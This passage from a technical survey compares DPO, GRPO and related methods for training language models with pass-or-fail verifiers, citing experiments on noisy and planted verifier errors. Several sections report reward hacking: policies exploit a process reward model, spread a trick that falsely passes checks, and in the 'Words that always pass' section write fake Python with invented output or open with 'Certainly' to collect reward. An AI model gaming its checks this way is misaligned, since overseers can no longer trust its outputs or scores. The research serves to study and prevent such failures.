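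Their remedy is to take the chosen response from all the samples but the rejected one from only five. They use the lowest of five to approximate $\mu-2\sigma$, although for normally distributed scores it averages about $\mu-1.2\sigma$. With 400 samples, the win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 49.1%, against 42.0% for best-versus-worst. But an earlier study had reported 48.2% for ordinary best-versus-worst DPO with five samples, so the gain from 80 times as many samples was only 0.9 percentage points.

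Test scores are rarely normally distributed, and a binary verifier gives only two scores, so choosing the response nearest to $\mu-2\sigma$ means choosing any failure at random. Graded test scores are closer to Xiao and colleagues' setting. If 10% of a policy's programs do not run, five samples include at least one of them 41% of the time, while 200 samples almost always do. With 200 samples, best-versus-worst pairing would therefore use a program that does not run as the rejected response for nearly every task.

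### How a false pass gets the largest weight

Sampling more also produces more false passes, which become the chosen responses on tasks that the policy cannot solve. If 1% of a policy's programs are wrong but pass every test, the chance of getting at least one such program rises from 5% with five independent samples to 87% with 200.

Gap weighting then makes the error count for more. Consider three programs for one task, whose ten tests include two with wrong expected outputs:

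- Program W is wrong but passes all 10 tests, because it reproduces the two wrong outputs and the others miss its bug.
- Program C is correct and passes 8.
- Program D is wrong and passes 2.

The table gives each pair's loss weight under three of the schemes, with the same settings as before.

| Pair | Gap | True order | OPTune | M-DPO | MADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W over D | 8 | hidden tie | 1.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |
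| C over D | 6 | right | 1.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| W over C | 2 | inverted | 0.88 | 2.13 | 1.13 |

M-DPO gives half of the total weight, the largest share, to the hidden tie because the false pass has the highest possible score, but it reduces the influence of the inverted pair. MADPO gives the inverted pair the most weight because that pair has the smallest gap. OPTune's weights are nearly equal, so it changes little. Best-versus-worst pairing would keep only W over D.

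A false pass can get extra weight from its score gap only if the scores are graded. Weights that correct for noisy labels are instead based on the probability that the label is wrong. A high test score is poor evidence about that probability when the tests are faulty.

### What ranks keep and lose

Replacing scores with ranks removes the dependence on the size of the gap. GOPO, a variant of GRPO that Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, build on, sorts the $G$ responses to a prompt and gives the response with rank $\rho$ the advantage

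$$A = 2 - \frac{4(\rho-1)}{G-1}$$

The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability. When advantages are based on rank, four programs that pass 10, 9, 2 and 0 tests get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, so the difference in advantage is the same between 10 and 9 passes as between 9 and 2. GRPO, which uses the scores, would give about 0.95, 0.75, −0.65 and −1.05. Ranks are useful if the order is more reliable than the numbers, as it may be with a reward model. With test counts, ranks exaggerate small differences and shrink large ones.

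Pronesti and colleagues combine a verifier with a process reward model, a trained model that scores the steps of a solution. Their method, G3PO, sorts responses first by whether the verifier accepts them and then by process score. Responses that tie on both get their average rank. In a group of six with three accepted responses, a rejected response with the highest process score ranks fourth and gets a value of −0.4. If responses were ranked by process score alone, it would rank first and get a value of 2.

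They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with eight responses per problem and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Scores used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Verifier | 37.4% |
| GOPO | Process score | 37.1% |
| GRPO | Sum with equal weights | 37.5% |
| GRPO | Sum with 80% on the verifier | 39.5% |
| G3PO | Verifier first, then process score | 42.1% |

The mathematics runs used a single seed, but G3PO beat every weighted sum on all seven benchmarks. The strict order seems to matter more than having a second score. It also limited the loss of accuracy when the policy learned to exploit the process reward model. After three times as much training, the average process score under GRPO with the summed rewards rose from 0.65 to 0.91, while accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. Under G3PO, the process score rose from 0.64 to 0.77, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to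 77.6%. Responses became much longer in both runs.

Under G3PO, nothing offsets the verifier's errors. A false pass ranks above every rejected response, however poor its reasoning, whereas in a weighted sum a low process score would count against it. Ranks do limit the effect. A lone false pass always gets an advantage of 2 under G3PO, while under GRPO it gets 2.5 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64. If the verifier gives the whole group the same verdict, G3PO ranks the responses by process score alone, so a problem that no response solves still changes the policy.

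### When differences beat absolute scores

All the pairwise losses so far turn scores into comparisons. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, asked when this is better than fitting the scores directly. They model the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = f(x,y) + b(x) + \text{noise}$$

where $f$ is the part to be learned and $b$ is an error that affects every response to the prompt equally. Pointwise regression fits $r$ itself, so $b$ can distort the result. Pairwise regression fits the difference between two responses' scores, and $b$ cancels, just as $Z(x)$ does in DPO.

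Suppose two of the ten tests have impossible expected outputs, so every program fails them. If both programs in the opening example would otherwise have passed those tests, their scores drop from 9 and 2 to 7 and 0, and the gap is still 7. A false pass changes the gap because it raises the score of only one response.

If two scores have independent errors of equal variance, the error in their difference has twice that variance. Pairs are also uninformative when the responses to a prompt are too similar. Lee and colleagues show this in a simulation where only one feature of a response affects its true value, and responses to the same prompt nearly always share that feature. If the less common version of the feature appears 2% of the time, only about 4% of pairs contain both versions. Pointwise regression did better there when $b$ was zero, since it could also learn from differences between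 prompts, but pairwise regression overtook it as $b$ grew. Their bounds for linear models also indicate that neither method is always better.

They also trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations of its responses, using 800 prompts and three learned reward models. They measured regret, the reward lost by picking the scorer's top-ranked response instead of the one with the highest reward. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, pairwise regression had lower regret for all three reward models, and with 512 the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. These scorers minimised squared error, so the result may not hold for DPO's logistic loss. The Bird runs used one pair per question, far fewer responses than the 64 at which pairwise regression became clearly better.

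## Stored pairs, fresh pairs and groups compared on mathematics

GRPO differs from offline DPO in two ways. It trains on responses that the current policy has just generated, and it uses a whole group of them instead of a pair. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) separated these differences in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by also running DPO on fresh pairs. Fresh responses raised accuracy by several points, while the choice between DPO and GRPO made almost no difference. GRPO's formula, when written out, is itself a weighted pairwise method, which makes the second result less surprising.

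### The Meta experiment

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems with reference answers. They removed proofs because an answer checker cannot easily grade them, multiple-choice questions because they reward guessing, and synthetic problems because their answers may be wrong. This left 261,440 problems. The verifier was Math-Verify, an open-source program that recognises equivalent forms of an answer, such as 2/4 and 0.5. For DPO, they randomly drew one passing and one failing response to each problem.

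A separate copy of the model generated the responses, and every $s$ training steps the pipeline replaced it with the latest policy. Online training used $s=1$, the semi-online runs used $s=10$ and $s=100$, and the offline run never replaced the copy. GRPO ran only online, with eight responses per problem. The table gives accuracy on three test sets, with the reported standard errors in brackets.

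| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% (1.6) | 33.9% (0.6) | 23.7% (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% (1.6) | 36.4% (0.6) | 28.8% (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9% (1.2) | 39.3% (0.4) | 35.1% (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% (1.1) | 39.4% (0.5) | 31.4% (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7% (1.2) | 39.6% (0.5) | 32.9% (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1% (1.3) | 38.8% (0.5) | 33.6% (5.1) |

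The last four rows are too close to rank. Their order changes between test sets, and on Math500 they span 1.7 points, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3. Those errors come from 50 sampling seeds and probably describe the spread between single passes through the test, since sampling noise in an average of 50 passes over 500 problems would be at most about 0.3 points. Neither figure includes variation between training runs. The lead over offline DPO is more secure, at 2.4 to 3.2 points on the NuminaMath test set with standard errors of 0.6 or less.

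Fresh responses may not explain that whole lead, because the semi-online and online DPO runs also updated their reference models along with the generating copy, while the offline run kept its original one. In a second experiment, on instruction following, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed. Online DPO still beat offline DPO, with a length-controlled win rate of 83.1% against 53.2% when GPT-4 was the judge. This suggests that fresh responses matter most, although the labels in that experiment came from a learned reward model rather than a verifier.

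The researchers also did not train GRPO on older responses, leaving that for future work. Yao et al. address that case in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* and propose two principles, restraining the policy updates and controlling which data the policy trains on.

### Shrinking responses and falling entropy

Online DPO sometimes failed even with fresh responses and a good verifier. Responses were more likely to collapse to a very short length when the reference model stayed fixed or training moved faster, and validation reward fell when they did. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lengths of the early responses, which peaked at both very short and very long. The short ones were more often correct, so the chosen response in a pair would tend to be shorter than the rejected one.

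They call the collapse reward hacking, but the policy's reward went down, so it was not getting wrong answers past the verifier. It seems to have learned that shorter responses are better, which was true in the early pairs, and then made its responses too short.

A fixed reference model is meant to hold the policy back, yet here it made this worse. DPO's pair weights may be the reason, though the experiment did not test this. On the policy's own samples, the implicit reward is positive on average and adds up over tokens, so longer responses tend to have higher implicit rewards. Suppose the average log-ratio is 0.02 per token and $\beta$ is 0.1. A 200-token response then has an implicit reward of 0.4, and a 1,000-token response has 2. If the short response is chosen, the margin is −1.6 and the pair's weight is 0.83. If the long one is chosen, the weight is 0.17. Pairs that favour brevity would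 therefore get about five times as much weight. Updating the reference model resets the margins to zero and removes this imbalance.

The researchers also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell substantially under both DPO and GRPO in every run where they measured it on current samples. They saw no such fall in the offline run, but they measured entropy on the stored responses in that run, so they could have missed one. Adding an entropy reward to semi-online DPO did not reliably keep entropy stable. Low entropy makes the responses to a problem more alike, so fewer problems probably have both a passing and a failing response to compare.

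Some runs also diverged suddenly. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits step size when gradients are tiny, made this less common.

### More pairs and the likelihood term

Adding the NLL term did not help in the online and semi-online runs. The log-probability of the chosen responses had not fallen much, so the term had little to correct. On GSM8K, by contrast, Pang and colleagues gained 11 points from adding it.

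Lanchantin and colleagues also tried GroupDPO, which pairs every passing response with every failing one and averages the DPO losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GroupDPO}} = \frac{1}{k(G-k)}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{passes}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{failures}} -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_i)-\hat r_\theta(y_j)\big)$$

$G$ is the number of responses and $k$ is the number that pass. The result was about the same as with one random pair, and adding a GRPO term to the loss made little difference.

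*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion on both points. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base online, with eight responses per problem and a rule-based answer check, and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. They divided the implicit rewards by response length. Besides the all-pairs loss, they tested one that compares the average implicit rewards of passing and failing responses, MPO's unweighted set loss, and a softmax loss that gives extra weight to the failing responses with the highest implicit rewards.

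| Loss | Without NLL | With NLL |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one random pair | 43.5% | 45.7% |
| All pairs | 45.9% | 46.6% |
| Difference of averages | 46.6% | 47.6% |
| MPO | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Softmax | 44.1% | 47.3% |

Every group loss beat single-pair DPO, and the NLL term helped all five. Several runs without it improved at first and then collapsed. The gaps are small, though, and Leng and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its score on mathematics tasks, so a difference of one or two points is hard to interpret.

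Their analysis implies that the all-pairs loss should make little difference. Its gradient equals the average gradient of a pair drawn at random from the same group, so using all pairs reduces the noise in each step without changing its expected direction. How much this helps presumably depends on how noisy training was without it.

The disagreement over the NLL term is harder to explain. Qwen3-4B-Base had no instruction training, which would fit the view of Xiong and colleagues that the term helps underprepared models. But Oh and colleagues found that the term lowered DPO's average by 2.6 points on the same base model when they trained on stored solutions. The length-normalised loss might also explain the disagreement, but neither group varied it alone.

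### Why unanimous verdicts give no signal

In the Meta runs, the pipeline skipped about half of the NuminaMath problems in each batch because all their responses passed or all failed, which leaves DPO without a pair. GRPO learns nothing from such a group either, since every reward equals the group's mean, so even eight wrong answers go unpenalised. (GRPO's separate KL penalty, if used, still applies.)

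If a response passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a unanimous group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The chance that a group of eight responses is unanimous, meaning all correct or all wrong, is 0.8% at a solve rate of $p=0.5$ but 66% at $p=0.05$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the same calculation to 215,608 problems with measured solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more problems to replace them.

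Larger groups recover some of the hard problems, though they also bring in more false passes.

### GRPO as a weighted pairwise method

GRPO starts from a response's reward minus the group's mean. This is the same as the average difference between that response's reward and every reward in the group:

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_i - r_j)$$

If one response in eight passes, its reward is 1 and the group's mean reward is 1/8. Subtracting the mean from its reward gives 7/8. This equals the average difference between its reward and each of the eight rewards in the group, which is 1 for the seven failing responses and 0 for itself.

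The same holds for the gradient. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO without the standard deviation follows an average over all pairs in the group:

$$\binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j)$$

This version compares each response with the mean of the others, which only rescales the result by $G/(G-1)$. Two responses with the same verdict contribute nothing. A pass and a failure contribute half the difference between their gradients (the pass's minus the failure's), and a DPO update has the same direction. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) includes the standard deviation and proves that, for binary rewards and without clipping (which limits how far one update can go), the GRPO and DPO gradients contain the same pairwise terms and differ only in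 the positive weights on them.

Meta's online DPO is even closer to GRPO. Its reference model is updated at every step, so the reference equals the policy whenever the pipeline computes a gradient. Every margin is then zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Averaged over the random choice of pair, the update for a problem points from the average failing response to the average passing one, exactly as in GRPO. The two methods differ mainly in how much weight they give each problem, so their similar scores are unsurprising.

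### The weights for $k$ passes

GRPO divides each difference from the mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With $k$ passes among $G$ responses, the mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Each pass therefore gets the weight

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-k/G}{\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

and each failure gets

$$A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{-k/G}{\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

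The table gives the weights for a group of eight, with and without the division.

| Passes | GRPO: pass | GRPO: failure | No division: pass | No division: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |

(If the software divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation, the lone pass gets 2.5 instead of 2.65.)

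GRPO gives the largest weight to the response whose label differs from all the others, and that label is also especially likely to be wrong. Suppose the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. Then 52% of the answers it accepts are wrong. A lone pass in this group is about as likely to be wrong as right, and GRPO reinforces it with a weight of +2.65 either way.

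On mathematics, the opposite error, in which a correct response is rejected in a group that otherwise passes, is probably more common, because answer checkers seldom accept a wrong number. One rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500. At that rate, about 84% of rejected responses are correct on a problem that the policy solves 98% of the time. If one response in a group of eight is rejected, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and so pushes down what is most likely a correct solution in an unusual notation. On a problem that the policy always solves, 39% of groups would contain exactly one such rejection if the checker's errors were independent.

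### Dropping the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") is a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. It also stops the loss from spreading a long wrong answer's penalty thinly over many tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO drops the division because the standard deviation is small in a group split seven to one, and dividing by it inflates the weights.

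This is true of the odd response out but not of the group as a whole. Bay and Yearick show that a group's total update is its standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of its passes and failures. This multiplier is largest when passes and failures are evenly split. Without division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared, which falls off faster as the split becomes uneven. GroupDPO with all margins at zero has no such multiplier. The table compares the multiplier with its value for an even split.

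| Method | 1 or 7 passes | 2 or 6 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDPO, or one random pair | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Of the three methods, DPO on fresh pairs gives the most influence to a group with a single pass or a single failure. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives such a group the least, but a lone pass still gets 1.75 times the weight of a pass in an evenly split group, compared with 2.65 times under standard GRPO.

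Dropping the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards protects against lone errors, but it also reduces the influence of rare correct solutions. In large groups, training without the division maximises the average pass rate $p$, while standard GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which rises more steeply near 0 and 1. Bay and Yearick calculate that very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, standard GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while the version without the division stalled on them.

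The choice seems to matter little in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared variants for 80 steps on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% on two seeds, and the standard method reached 52.6%. This difference is no larger than the spread between seeds. The Meta result isn't evidence either way, because the GRPO formula that Lanchantin and colleagues give has no division.

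In a group of two, the smallest possible, the weights are +1 and −1 if the verdicts differ, so no response can get a weight of 2.65. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) prove in *It Takes Two* that a response's average weight over many pairs is its reward minus the true pass rate, as it would be in a large group without division by the standard deviation. In their experiments on mathematics, groups of two kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16 while using an eighth of the responses.

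That percentage includes the accuracy the models already had before training. For DS-1.5B, one of the three models, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 9.3 points with groups of two and by 10.9 with groups of 16, so groups of two kept about 85% of the gain. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw some benefit from larger groups, up to a point. GRPO scored 55.7% on MATH-500 with four responses per problem, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve.

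### Fresh samples with a flawed verifier

Fresh sampling can correct the over-optimization seen with stored pairs on Bird, because queries that do not run would become rejected responses in the next batch. It did not prevent the length collapse, which happened in online runs where the verifier was checking every new answer.

If the verifier is flawed, fresh sampling also lets the policy search for responses that the verifier wrongly accepts. Suppose that 0.1% of a policy's responses use a trick that always passes, on problems that the policy cannot otherwise solve. Eight stored responses to each of 10,000 problems would contain about 80 uses of the trick, and offline training could never add more. Online, each success makes the trick more common in the next batch. As its frequency rises from 0.1% to 1% and then 10%, the share of groups of eight that contain it grows from 0.8% to 8% and then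 57%. Training on these groups reinforces the trick, on problems that previously gave no signal. Once nearly every response uses it, the responses in each group again get the same label, and the comparison provides no gradient to undo it. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, and planted errors have produced this kind of collapse in experiments.

The instruction-following runs by Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta show a milder form of this. The reward model favoured long answers, and responses generally grew longer during online and semi-online training. The policy also improved, with a higher win rate even after correction for length. But online DPO on those prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on mathematics and instruction following together gave 57.3%, so the answer checker seems to have prevented that loss.

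The weighting formula can also affect how fast a policy learns to exploit a flawed reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images, using a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. A larger model classified 48% to 53% of the outputs as reward hacking under GRPO, and 67% to 68% under RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other responses without dividing by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend GRPO when the reward is unreliable.

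That advice probably does not carry over to a binary verifier. With rewards of +5 and −1, a response that is the only one of eight to use the phrase gets a weight of 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. With rewards of 1 and 0, it gets 1 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduced the weight on the trick in their test because the reward for it was so large. With a pass-or-fail check, the division would increase the weight on a lone false pass.

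## Verifier errors planted on purpose

With most verifiers, nobody knows exactly which verdicts are wrong. Four studies from 2026 add errors to a checker that they treat as exact, so they can compare each response's flawed score with its true one. Three train with GRPO or a close variant, and the fourth uses REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy gradient method, with GRPO's comparison within groups. None uses DPO. Random errors mostly slowed training, but some errors that the policy could learn to trigger halted its progress or destroyed its ability to do the task.

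### How random errors scale the learning signal

Youden's index is the difference $J=t-f$ between a verifier's true-positive rate $t$ and its false-positive rate $f$. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often.

If a share $p$ of the policy's responses are correct, the average reward is

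$$q = pt + (1-p)f = f + Jp$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward. In a large group, this leaves an average of

$$t - q = J(1-p) \ \text{ for correct responses}, \qquad f - q = -Jp \ \text{ for wrong ones}$$

A perfect verifier would give $1-p$ and $-p$, so random errors multiply both values by $J$. On MATH-500, $J$ is 0.90 for the rule checker and 0.50 for the LLM verifier. If its errors were random, the LLM verifier would supply about half the signal of a perfect one.

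GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change. Relative to a perfect verifier, the signal in a large group becomes

$$J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

The type of error now matters as well as the total. For example, a verifier that only makes false negatives (rejecting 70% of correct responses) and one that only makes false positives (accepting 70% of wrong ones) both have $J=0.3$. On a problem with a 10% pass rate, the first keeps 53% of the signal and the second keeps 20%. At a 90% pass rate, the figures swap.

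Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this result to model how GRPO changes the pass rate of one problem over time. In the simplest version, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, the rate of change is

$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\tau$ is training time and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the pass rate rises towards 1 if $J$ is positive, stays where it is if $J$ is zero, and falls towards 0 if $J$ is negative. As long as $J$ is positive, random errors change how long training takes but not where it ends.

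This conclusion has limits even within the model. A problem that the policy never solves stays unsolved, because there is no correct response to reinforce. With a KL penalty, the pass rate settles at an intermediate level that depends on $J$, so the errors change the end point.

### Code training at positive, zero and negative J

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B with 10,239 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program and then flipped the verdict at random, with separate probabilities for correct and wrong programs. They trained with GRPO, using eight programs per problem and no KL penalty, and did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Before training, the model scored about 12.8% on 594 validation problems.

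| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

As predicted, accuracy rose whenever $J$ was positive, barely changed at zero, and fell almost to nothing at −0.1. That last fall is strikingly large for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer responses, which their software cut off and scored as failures. This would have pushed $J$ down further.

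All the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when scores still differed by up to 6 points among the settings with positive $J$. The experiment therefore does not show that noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones.

The two runs at $J=0.3$ suggest that false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say their theory supports this, but the part they cite predicts the reverse. It says that near the end of training, the remaining error shrinks faster if the verifier has no false negatives, and these runs were far from that stage. The formula for the relative signal fits the result better, because it gives the false-negative verifier a stronger signal than the false-positive one when the pass rate is below one half. At a pass rate of 12.8%, the signal would be 2.3 times as strong in a large group. In groups of eight, the ratio drops to about 1.25, because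 a verifier that rejects most correct programs often rejects all eight. False positives may therefore be worse mainly on problems that the policy usually fails.

### Flips for a whole group or a single sample

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied which test results flip together. They trained with GRPO on the 374 training problems in MBPP, sampling 16 programs per problem. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share that a program passes. The errors took four forms:

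- each test result flips independently
- all the test results of one program flip together
- one test flips for every program in the group
- every test flips for every program in the group

The table gives the final reward on 90 validation problems, measured with the correct tests, when 10% of results were flipped in training.

| Flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.487 | 0.609 |
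| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test across the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| One whole program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test result | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping whole groups did little harm at rates up to 30%. In a larger set of runs on Qwen3 8B, the average of two late evaluations was 0.890 without flips, 0.884 at 20%, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. The 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss remains possible. Most other kinds of flip had only one or two runs.

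A whole-group flip is an unusually mild error for GRPO. It turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If a share $\varepsilon$ of groups flips, the average advantage is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the clean one, so flipping 20% of groups leaves 60% of the signal. The other 80% of groups contain no errors. If every program in a group is equally bad, their rewards stay equal after a flip, so the group has no effect on training.

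Independent flips have the same $J$ but damage the comparison inside every group. Suppose the verdict is pass or fail and one of 16 programs is correct. Flipping 10% of groups lowers the correct program's average advantage from 3.9 to 3.1. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowers it to 2.3, because at least one wrong program usually passes too. False passes also produce random updates from problems where all 16 programs are wrong.

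The format penalty also makes the results at high noise harder to interpret. Responses without a proper code block got −0.25, which the flips never changed. Early responses often ran out of space before giving any code, so part of the improvement in all these runs may come from the model learning to finish its answers.

### Reconciling the noise results

Plesner and colleagues found that verifier errors removed a much smaller share of the training gain than Rad and colleagues did. In Plesner's experiments, Qwen3 8B kept 92% of its improvement when individual test results flipped at random ($J=0.8$), while in Rad's, Qwen2.5-3B kept about 73% at $J=0.7$. The difference in $J$ may explain part of this gap. The clean MBPP runs also reached their best scores around step 209 of 259 on average, so a slower run had time to catch up.

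Both studies also draw new errors each time a problem comes up. At a flip rate of 10%, every MBPP problem has a $J$ of 0.8. But a wrong answer key gives its problem a negative $J$ every time, even if the average over all problems is high.

Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the conflicts in the wider literature to such differences in the kind of error. They cite work by Zhu and Kang in which replacing answer keys with the model's own wrong answers lowered scores on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. In another study they cite, which trained with a KL penalty and without clipping, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points.

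The type of policy seems to matter too. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues used PPO and flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for only 30% of questions were flipped, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Errors from an actual model do more harm to training than their rate suggests. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of passing test results, so the weaker judge's main problem was probably false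 positives. A firmer conclusion is difficult because each judge had only one run and the two judges scored different policies.

### Words that always pass

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* plants errors that depend on what a response contains. The task is to add and subtract decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generates each new problem and computes its exact answer. The researchers trained two models with GRPO, using the loss normalisation from DAPO, for 500 steps with four responses per problem. The table gives pass@1, the share of single attempts that are truly correct, on 500 new problems. Each row after the first is a separate run.

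| Error in the training verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects responses with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
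| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the "python" trigger, the policy learned to write Python-like code instead of just adding the word to an ordinary solution. It couldn't run the code, so it invented the output. In one case, it gave −33.0534 for a sum that equals 79.637. With the "Certainly" trigger, it began its responses with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every response passed, the rewards within a group no longer differed, and the policy stopped improving.

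$J$ was never negative in the "python" run. The verifier still accepted every correct answer, so $t$ was 1 and $J$ could only fall from near 1 towards 0. The theory predicts that learning would slow and then stop, but accuracy fell almost to zero. The derivation does not apply here because it assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to pass. In this run, wrong responses with code always passed and those without code never did, so training could favour one kind of wrong response over the other.

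Suppose that 10 responses in a batch of 200 contain code, and that all 10 are wrong but pass the verifier. The other 190 attempt the arithmetic, and 38 of them (20%) are correct. The average reward is 48/200, or 0.24. Responses with code score 0.76 above that average, while attempts at arithmetic score 0.04 below it on average. Training also reinforces the 38 correct answers, but it favors code because code earns the reward more reliably.

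The researchers then tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers on OLMo3-7B, with one run for each. For every phrase they measured its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under true rewards, of the responses that contain it. A positive value means that responses with the phrase are correct more often than others. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
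|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The policy trained with "Reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The policy trained with "let me verify" stopped using the phrase and learned the arithmetic almost as well as with a clean verifier. But a rare trigger isn't always safe, since the paper also reports complete collapse even when the initial false-positive rate was very low.

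The same error can be harmless for one policy and serious for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. A verifier that accepted approximate answers made this model collapse at most tolerances, while the two base models only levelled off. The qualitative results for the base models held over three seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model behaved the same way.

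### Policies that avoid false negatives

Systematic false negatives did much less damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected correct answers containing a common formula marker, the models stopped using it and finished within half a point of the clean run.

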